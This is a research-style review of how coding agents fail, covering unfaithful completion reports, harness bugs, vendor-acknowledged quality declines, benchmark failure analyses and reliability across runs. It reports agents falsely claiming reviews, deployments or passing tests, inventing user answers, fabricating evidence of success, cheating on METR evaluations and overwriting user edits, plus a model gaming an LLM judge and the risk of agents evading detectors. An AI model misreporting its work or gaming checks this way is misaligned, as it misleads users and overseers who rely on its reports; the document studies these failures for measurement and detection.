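A claim is unsupported if the evidence is not enough to establish it, though it may still be true. It is false if it does not match the facts. It is deceptive only if the agent had information showing it was wrong and made the claim anyway to mislead the user.

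The agent's report that the plugin should start normally was unsupported when written, and the user's next attempt showed that it was false. The explanation of the silent recording stayed unsupported because later tests never established whether the suspected component was at fault. The statement "Deployed and healthy" was false from the start, but its wording doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the version number in the health check or meant to deceive.

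None of the five rates measures deception. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and they describe one way a false claim can arise by mistake. They gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, then claimed to have checked the proof line by line. They suggest the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory.

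Even the agent that invented sixteen answers may not have intended to mislead anyone. In its written reasoning, it treated each invented answer as the user's real choice. When challenged, it wrote that it had been making up the decisions, but that admission, like the PocketOS agent's, is weak evidence of its motive.

Better evidence of deception would be a transcript in which the agent notes in its reasoning that a test failed but reports that it passed. Transluce treats this as one sign of a severe case. But its 1.8% figure also includes cases counted as severe for other reasons, such as their consequences, so it does not measure how often agents deceive.

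### Does training reward the appearance of success?

In AgentSWE, all nine contradicted reports made the work sound better than it was. If agents were merely careless, some of their mistakes should have made it sound worse. Yang and colleagues' 339 claims don't help test this, because users rarely complain that an agent achieved more than it reported.

One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of completion. An automatic test, a person or another model grades the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader cannot check all the work, "I reviewed every file" may score as well as a real review, while "I reviewed 60 of the 100 files" may score worse. This would make false claims more likely on long tasks, where the work takes far more effort but the claim is just as easy to make. On short tasks, the model usually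 does the work, so its claim is true.

Smyth and colleagues consider two versions of this idea. In one, graders cannot detect false claims during training, so they reward them. In the other, the training tasks are easy enough that models always finish them, so training never penalises models for claiming to have finished work they have not done.

There is some evidence that models learn to claim success when graders reward the appearance of it. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict tool output learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making its predictions more accurate.

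Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* informally describes agents overselling their work. Its author mostly uses agents on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledges that this probably makes the problem more common and more visible. That fits the hypothesis, since a grader would also struggle to check those results, but one person's experience cannot show what happened in training.

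OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests of the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% of incomplete reviews were still misleading. The effects of training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious but possible ones, or graders may be only part of the cause.

Some unfaithful claims must be ordinary mistakes. An agent that fails to notice a bug will report that its code works, whatever its training rewarded, and many of the 71 claims about unhandled situations could be mistakes of this kind. Error explains the false claims about file reviews less well, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If they had lost count, false claims should have been more common when only a few files were left unread.

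A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, each with a different grader. The first copy's grader would see only the final result and the report, while the second copy's grader would check each claim against the record of the work. Researchers would then compare the copies' reports on new tasks where both had completed the same amount of work. Fewer unfaithful claims from the second copy would support the hypothesis, and no difference would count against it. Yang and colleagues propose a similar comparison, but neither they nor Smyth and colleagues have run one.

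The graders in such an experiment would also have to penalise excessive caution, because an agent can avoid every false claim by claiming nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest writing three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too hedged, and checking that the accurate one scores highest.

### Checking reports automatically

The records that show a claim is unfaithful are usually already on the developer's machine, so software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool based on GPT-6 Astra. It reads an agent's report and the session up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and judges each one, giving the supporting evidence. It has no access to any later complaints from the user.

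Human labels matched 90.93% of FaithDetector's flags (its precision), and it flagged 86.98% of the claims that the researchers had labelled unfaithful (its recall). The published rates imply about 463 flagged claims, of which 42 were false alarms, and about 63 unfaithful claims that it missed.

In one report, FaithDetector caught an agent that claimed to have built infinite scrolling when the page used a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

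The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the same records with a one-sentence request to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. So a developer without a special tool can expect some help from a strong model asked to compare a report with the session log.

These results come from the same public dataset that inspired the detector's design, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. They have not tested the detector in companies' private projects. They also warn that an agent trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

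A detector that reads only the log also cannot establish facts the log doesn't record. If an agent never checked which version a server was running, the detector can flag "deployed" as unsupported, but somebody still has to check the server to see whether the claim is true. Developers should directly check claims that affect what they merge or release. Looking at the pull request exposed the false "Done", and checking the running service's version number would have exposed the false deployment report.

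## How many failures come from the tool rather than the model?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of coding agents' failures the harness causes. Most reports in public bug trackers concern the harness, while most complaints in session logs concern the model's behaviour, and many failures in each source are missing from the other. Some failures happen only when the model does something unexpected and the harness handles it badly. Anthropic has twice traced a decline in Claude Code's quality to changes outside the model.

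### What 3,864 bug reports contain

Zhang and colleagues started with 6,051 closed reports labelled as bugs in the public trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Two researchers read each report independently. They removed duplicates, tests, reports about abandoned features and problems users had caused, which left 3,864. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

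Three researchers then developed categories from 600 reports, 200 for each tool, and applied them to the rest. They assigned each report one root cause based on its description, error logs and discussion. They did not reproduce the bugs, and the kappa appears to measure agreement only on which reports to keep. The exact counts therefore make the causes look more certain than they are.

| Root cause | Example | Reports | Share |
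|---|---|---|---|
| API and integration | The model's servers reject a badly formed request | 826 | 21.4% |
| Configuration and setup | An update fails to install | 613 | 15.9% |
| User interface | A keyboard shortcut does nothing | 430 | 11.1% |
| Environment and platform | The tool will not start with an unsupported version of Node.js, the software it runs on | 404 | 10.5% |
| Model behaviour | The model ignores an explicit instruction | 385 | 10.0% |
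| Performance and resource limits | A task runs out of memory | 313 | 8.1% |
| Command execution | The harness misreads part of a command | 262 | 6.8% |
| State and context | The harness does not save a session | 253 | 6.5% |
| Code and file handling | The harness loses track of changes to a file | 218 | 5.6% |
| Permissions and security | The tool lacks the access it needs | 160 | 4.1% |

An API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another, such as from the harness to the model's servers. API, integration and configuration errors together account for 37.3% of the reports. The 10.0% for model behaviour is slightly too high, because it includes 80 reports in which a model or subscription was misidentified and 16 about content filters. Without those, the figure is 7.5%.

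The most common symptoms were API errors (18.3% of reports), problems with the terminal's display or input (14.0%), and failed commands (12.7%). When Zhang and colleagues sorted the bugs by the part of the tool involved, 37.6% were in the routing of tool calls, 25.0% in the execution of commands, and only 6.4% in planning and communication with the model.

A few of these harness bugs look like the model failures described earlier. In 151 reports, a status message did not match what had happened, compared with 45 in which the agent claimed an action it had not carried out. A false success message can therefore come from ordinary program code as well as from the model's report of its work.

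### Why these shares don't apply to all failures

Zhang and colleagues attribute 145 reports (3.8%) to the model not following instructions, while Tang and colleagues attribute 48.50% of command-line episodes to the same cause. The results are compatible because the teams collected failures in very different ways.

A developer who can't log in has to stop working and has a good reason to file a report. A developer whose agent ignores a naming rule will usually correct it and carry on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains the small share for model behaviour. An invented example shows how large the effect could be:

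| Source of failure | Failures | Share users report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Model | 900 | 1% | 9 |

Here the harness causes 10% of the failures but accounts for 85% of the reports.

The selection rules add to the imbalance, since Zhang and colleagues excluded most one-off model mistakes and used only closed reports. Maintainers can close a report once they fix the code, but a complaint about the model's judgement has no such clear endpoint, so more of those complaints may have stayed open.

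Session logs have the opposite bias and undercount tool failures. A tool that won't start produces no session to study, and a developer whose screen flickers has little reason to tell the agent about it. Combining the two datasets wouldn't correct the biases, because nobody knows how many failures each one misses.

### When the model and the harness both contribute

Some bugs appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, call these "agent-reactive" bugs. They searched the issue trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. The study does not include Claude Code, and the researchers mention its closed source code as an obstacle.

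The researchers narrowed 32,373 issues to 3,037 bug reports that involved a call to the model and had enough discussion to analyse. They read these and found 255 agent-reactive bugs (8.4%). For Codex and Gemini CLI alone, they found 172 in 2,164 reports (7.9%). These percentages are again shares of reports, with the same reporting bias.

One of the Codex reports, issue 4337, shows how such a bug develops:

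1. The model requests a shell command in the correct format.
2. The harness runs the command, which starts a second program.
3. The command reaches its time limit. The harness stops it, but the second program keeps running.
4. The second program holds open the channel that carries the command's output, and the harness waits for that channel to close.
5. The channel stays open. The user sees that Codex is still "working", but nothing happens.

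The model made no mistake here. Most commands would not have triggered the fault, so a few simple tests of the harness could easily miss it. A more capable model would not fix the fault, because it is normal for a command to start a second program.

In issue 13491, the model was more clearly at fault. A Codex agent handed a task to a subagent, and the harness gave the subagent a copy of the main agent's conversation, followed by a note to treat the next message as its own task. The subagent ignored the note, behaved as if it were the main agent and tried to start its own subagents. However, the harness had placed the note after a long conversation in which the model had a different role.

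The harness also affects how the same kind of model error appears to the user. Chen and colleagues compared cases where the model called a real tool with a value the harness could not handle. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases caused a crash. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and 13 of 29 cases became loops of failed attempts. CrewAI showed a raw programming error in 5 of 7 cases. A count of crashes would therefore make LangChain's models look the worst at calling tools, even if they made the same errors as the others.

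### Errors without a warning

The most common symptom is a silent error, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong.

| Symptom | Codex | Gemini CLI | Two frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 19 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 46 | 71 |
| Error message in place of an answer | 6 | 14 | 14 | 34 |
| Repeated failed attempts | 11 | 18 | 4 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
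| All reports | 82 | 90 | 83 | 255 |

In one Codex case, compaction left the files the agent had already edited out of its summary. The agent then wrote a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. In another case, the agent said it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools and watched a request go through. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

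Silent errors make up 42% of the agent-reactive reports. Their share of actual bugs is probably higher, because users are less likely to notice and report a silent error than a crash.

### Disagreement over where to fix a bug

Users mostly want changes to the harness. In 114 of the 255 reports, a user submitted code to change it, and in another 54, a user blamed the harness alone or together with the model. Users blamed only the model in seven. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed the problem to the model in 39. They responded to another 116 reports without deciding where the fix belonged, and did not respond to the remaining 38.

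For the two frameworks, Chen and colleagues kept only reports with a linked pull request, which partly explains the high number of user-submitted changes. Users also have a reason to focus on the harness, because they can edit open-source code but can't retrain the model.

In Codex issue 5807, a user and an OpenAI developer disagreed about whether to fix a failure in the tool or in the model. Codex had overwritten the user's edits without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying a change. The developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The proposal sounds like a sensible safeguard, but the developer didn't explain in the published exchange why the earlier attempt failed.

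Only 19 of the 255 reports involve such direct conflicts. They are concentrated in cases where the model ignored instructions or made false statements, which are also the hardest cases for a harness to check. Developers merged harness changes for 22 of 62 reports about unexpected tool values, often to reject invalid values before the tool ran. They did so for only 1 of 20 reports about false statements. A program can test for a missing file path much more easily than it can test whether a statement like "I checked the page" is true.

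### Declines that the companies acknowledged

Zhang's and Chen's teams studied individual bugs, but sometimes many users report that a product has become worse over a few weeks. Anthropic has published two accounts of such periods, and OpenAI one, about Codex. The table lists the main faults with known dates, including a Codex fault that a user found later.

| What changed | When | What users could notice | Known reach |
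|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts | From August 5, 2025; fix deployed September 4 | Worse responses | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A server setting corrupted some of Claude's output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
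| A fault on the servers sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | Late August to September 12, 2025 | Inconsistent quality | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Less intelligent work | Not published |
| Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
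| Codex withheld certain library settings from the programs it ran | October 1, 2025 to January 9, 2026 | Much slower programs | Not published |

### Claude Code in August and September 2025

In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a Claude Code user described worse edits, lost context and contradictions. Anthropic had received similar complaints since early August but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August.

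Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, initially listed two faults. On September 9, the developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice from the company that said the longer-lasting fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described three faults and reported that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

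A small percentage of requests can affect a large percentage of users because each user sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one bad response. But in practice, once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests tended to go there too, so some people had a long run of bad responses while others noticed nothing.

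These faults were in the servers and software that run the model, not in the harness, and Anthropic had not replaced the model. Anthropic deployed the routing fix after 30 days, but the fix did not reach all of its cloud partners until September 18.

Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline that users reported. The company explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a score based on the final result may not change. A developer would still notice the extra time and corrections. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

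### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the second decline to three changes to the product around the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights had not changed.

One of the three was a deliberate decision to lower the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic made the change because some users faced very long waits. Its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it after 34 days. The company had knowingly accepted somewhat weaker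 results from the product in exchange for speed, though its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models may still be true of the models themselves.

The deletion of earlier reasoning was a programming error. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less record of why it had made its earlier choices. gu-log (2026), a blog that quotes the same account, dates the fix to April 10. The remaining change was a restriction in the prompt, and Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20.

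The whole period lasted 47 days. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the problem while users assumed the fault was theirs. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. An AI executive at AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23, but does not seem to have published how many users were affected.

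### Codex in October 2025

OpenAI's investigation of Codex was less conclusive. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. According to *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, a blog post by the software vendor Apidog, OpenAI responded by retiring older hardware, refining compaction and adding a better feedback command, among other changes.

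At least one fault remained. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer named Fitch describes a security change that shipped on October 1, 2025. It removed settings that tell programs where to find shared libraries, which are code that many programs load. Fitch explains that without these settings, programs often loaded a different library and ran far more slowly, rather than stopping with an error. He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

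This is one user's account of his own discovery, but he links to the public bug report, the merged fix and the release notes. The fault lasted 100 days, and the repair took one day after somebody found the cause. It would have affected only developers whose programs needed those settings, so it can't explain most of the complaints about Codex. But it shows that a company can investigate a decline in good faith and still miss a fault.

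### A product can change while its name stays the same

The default reasoning effort in Claude Code with Opus changed between February and late March 2026, and by late March a session left idle over lunch could lose its earlier reasoning. A developer who used it at both times could reasonably have thought the product was the same. A researcher who tested the same model through the API would have found no decline, because the changes did not affect the API. Scores for a model therefore can't show whether a product built on it still works as well as before.

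Average rates can also hide a decline that is severe for the people it affects. Suppose an agent normally fails in 20% of sessions, and a fault raises this to 40% for one session in twenty. The overall rate rises only from 20% to 21%. A company would need about 25,500 sessions from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at a 5% significance level.

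Within the affected group, about 80 sessions before the change and 80 after would be enough to detect it. One developer with five sessions per working day would need 16 working days on each side, and her tasks would have to stay equally difficult throughout. She might be right that the tool had become worse long before she could prove it, or her tasks might just have been harder that week.

The same problem affects the rates from session logs. Tang and colleagues' data run from February 2025 to April 2026 and overlap both of Claude Code's acknowledged declines. Their rate of 0.051 episodes per message is therefore an average over many versions of the product, some of them faulty. Their LLM judge also had no access to what the harness had deleted. If Claude Code cleared the model's reasoning and the agent then contradicted an earlier decision, the log would show the contradiction but not the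 deletion.

A useful failure rate therefore needs a date, a harness version, a model name and the main settings, including reasoning effort. Testers can check whether the harness caused a change by running the same tasks with the same model in an old and a new version of the harness. Server faults are harder for outsiders to isolate, because users can choose their version of Claude Code but not the server that handles their requests. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. Such tests also need to run through Claude Code, because tests of the model alone would have missed the changes of March 2026.

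## What do controlled tests show about how runs fail?

When a coding agent does worse one week than the last, its user can rarely tell whether the tool, the model or the work has changed. In a controlled test, researchers can keep all three fixed, then review the failed attempts, or runs, to find where each went wrong.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,794 runs on tasks from Terminal-Bench, of which 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment and tests that check the final result. The runs cover 89 tasks and every combination of seven models and three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, then two people checked them against the full record and made the final decision. The harnesses come from research projects, so the study did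 not test Claude Code or Codex CLI.

### Onset, lock-in and observability

Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed run, counting in steps. Each step is one round of reasoning and one action.

- **Onset** is the step with the decisive error, the one that eventually makes the run fail. The agent may have made and corrected other errors before it.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never gets back on course. The annotators identify it in hindsight, so it shows that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.
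- **Observability** is the first visible sign that something has gone wrong, such as an error message.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository and commit it:

1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing. The agent took this as success, but it was still outside the repository. This was the onset.
2. At step 6, it tried to create a branch, again got no output, and committed itself to building the site in the wrong folder. This was lock-in.
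3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site without an error.
4. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to Git, which replied that the folder was "not a git repository". This was the first observable sign.

The command at step 2 probably produced no error because of how it was written. It searched for the repository's hidden Git folder and moved to wherever that was. If such a search finds nothing, the command stays in the current folder without reporting an error. Git would normally have reported an error at step 6, and the published example does not explain why it didn't. If the agent had printed the name of its current folder at step 3, it would have discovered the mistake before writing any pages.

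### Most failed runs go wrong early

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in, when the run stopped being recoverable, and about 16 for the first visible sign of failure. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, shorter than the five steps between their medians. There was no gap in 39.1% of failed runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

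The annotators also assigned each decisive error a cause:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable plan but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
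| Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent misused information that it had or could have obtained. One agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The message meant only that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command used `&&` to create the folder and then run `sudo` only if the first step succeeded. The same message came back, which meant that the folder now existed. The agent nevertheless created another folder in its home directory, set the correct access rules there and checked them carefully.

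Ignored requirements account for a far smaller share of failures in the Terminal-Bench runs than in Tang and colleagues' session logs, where they caused about half of the command-line episodes. Terminal-Bench tests only the final result, so an agent can still pass after breaking a rule about how to work, such as "ask before you edit", even though a developer would object.

### Successful runs also contain errors

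Among the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal far more often in successful runs (92%) than in failed ones (37%). The response rates must exclude runs without a signal, since only 74% of successful runs had one.

Part of this difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues counted responses. In failed runs, they counted only responses before lock-in, and the first sign often appeared after lock-in. Successful runs have no lock-in, so a response at any point counted. A response that works also prevents lock-in. The gap is still large enough to suggest that ignoring error messages is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that 92% of failed runs would have succeeded if the agents had reacted.

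After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs ended quickly. In 24%, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps, and these runs used 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In others, the agent repeated the same approach or ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. Fabricated evidence of success appeared in 26% of failed runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts, so an agent that has spent a dozen steps repairing the same fault may have misdiagnosed the problem.

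A second model could in principle monitor a run and interrupt it when it goes wrong. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, 82% of its warnings were correct, but it detected only 18.2% of the cases that had already locked in. Giving it the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised the detection rate to 28.8%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, when a warning would have been most useful.

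Agents can also write software that hides errors from the people who later use it. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one application, the agent's code caught an error but left the screen showing "Generating…" indefinitely. The study, from November 2025, is small and qualitative and gives no failure rates.

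### Newer models and harder tasks

The models in Zhao's study date from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. Their pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, depending on the model and the harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 19% in MiniSWE and 40% in Terminus2.

Models and the benchmark have both changed a good deal since then:

| Terminal-Bench version | Tasks | Top scores |
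|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 89 | Below 65% in the paper that introduced it |
| 2.1 | 89 | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 3.0 | 74 | 34.4% at release (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 4.0 | 66 | 59.6% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) |

The paper *Terminal-Bench* gives the result for version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives Astra's score and adds that every task in that version has been solved, and its *Agentic Coding* gives the number of tasks in version 4.0. Scores fell at version 3.0 because the tasks were harder. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The same model therefore fails on 16% or 66% of tasks depending on which ones the organisers choose, and a developer can't use either figure to predict how often it will fail on her own tasks.

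Some recorded failures also came from problems with the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including instructions with unnecessary requirements and tests that checked too little. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the agents' ranking. Zhao's 89 tasks come from a pool of 240 and may not be the same ones. If they have similar defects, some of the 1,184 failed runs would have passed better tests.

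It's unclear whether the early onset and late warning signs persist in current models. Their high scores on version 2.1 show that they now avoid or repair many errors on tasks of that difficulty, but not what happens in the runs that still fail, which nobody seems to have annotated in the same detail.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that usually succeeds on a single task can still be likely to fail at least once in a day's work. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

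Runs are often not independent, so the actual result can be better or worse than this calculation suggests. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 10. Its average is still 90%, but if it attempts every task eight times, it will succeed all eight times on 90 of them, rather than the 43 expected if runs were independent. But if an unnoticed error in the first request of a sequence breaks the third, the agent's success rate on separate tasks overstates its chance of finishing the sequence. A server fault can also cause a whole afternoon of otherwise unrelated runs to fail.

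*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 109 coding tasks, with each model attempting every task twice. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Success per run | Success in both runs | Expected if independent | Success in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 40% | 22% |
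| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 34% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 27% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 23% | 38% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 16% | 28% |

All five agents succeeded in both runs of a task more often than they would have if the runs were independent, because some tasks are easier than others. But on about a fifth of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one run and failed in the other. If a given run succeeded, the chance that its other run of the same task also succeeded was about 83%. The success rates of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 differed by 6 percentage points on single runs but by 13 points on succeeding in both runs. Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user in each run, whose messages could vary.

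In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on tasks outside coding. They gave each model five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and scored its consistency from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 on a task if all five attempts have the same outcome, even if they all fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. Even recent models had low consistency, although the researchers had switched off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models' results also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions without altering their meaning.

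More recent models have the same problem. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. These are not coding tasks, so the exact rate may differ for coding agents.

Terminal-Bench uses repeated runs to decide when a task has become too easy. Before version 4.0, its organisers removed tasks that every model in the latest generation had solved in five out of five runs. They removed only 2 of the 74 tasks for this reason. A single failure by any of those models was enough to keep a task in the set.

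### Higher reliability means shorter tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

A simple calculation shows how much shorter it could be. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the same risk of failure in every hour of a task:

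| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

These figures assume that the risk of failure stays constant during a task, whereas METR estimates its horizons from test results. The real drop can be steeper or shallower because the risk may vary, and Zhao's finding that decisive errors come early suggests that it does. Under the constant-risk assumption, a developer who can accept one failure in five should delegate tasks only about a third as long as the 50% horizon.

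The horizon also depends on whether cheating counts as success. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

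### What changes when there is a user

Terminal-Bench and similar tests leave out the user so that the task and outcome are known. Nobody corrects the agent, redirects it or changes the goal halfway through. Most of the real sessions that Baumann and colleagues recorded involve several rounds of such intervention. Some recent benchmarks therefore use a language model to play the developer.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, tested agents on two versions of 75 coding tasks. In one version, the agent received complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and revealed the remaining requirements one at a time. The researchers modelled this user on a demanding type of developer, common in Baumann's dataset, who writes short messages and keeps finding things to correct. Both versions used the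 same final checks.

| Model | Complete instructions | Simulated user | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 |

With only 75 tasks, Sonnet's small drop could be due to chance, but the drops for the two strongest models are too large for that. The user's demanding manner explains only a little of the decline, because Opus 4.8 still solved only 29.3% of the tasks with a neutral simulated user who supplied requirements when asked. Most of the difficulty seems to come from receiving the requirements in pieces.

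Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label why 287 runs failed. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings or bad assumptions made up about another 14%. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, but they failed most tasks because one missing or faulty part can make a run fail the final check.

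In about 12% of the labels, the failure was attributed to the simulated user, which had never mentioned a requirement. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failed runs would have succeeded without this omission, its score would rise to only about 35%. The correction could be larger because a run can have several labels, but it probably wouldn't close the gap.

*SWE-Together* takes its tasks from recorded sessions instead of adapting an existing benchmark. A simulated user is given the original developer's goals and follow-up messages, and decides after each of the agent's turns whether to send a follow-up. Wu and colleagues count this user's corrections, with a mild hint counting as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per run, while MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17 and still succeeded less often. Across the seven models, those with higher success rates needed fewer corrections (correlation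 −0.92).

Opus 4.8's 63% success rate is better than it sounds, because the code from the original sessions, where it could be scored, passed only about 78% of the time. Some of the goals, such as explaining a change to the user, can't be checked from the finished code. The 63% also can't be compared with the model's 26.7% on *SWE-INTERACT*, because the two benchmarks use different tasks, harnesses and standards of success.

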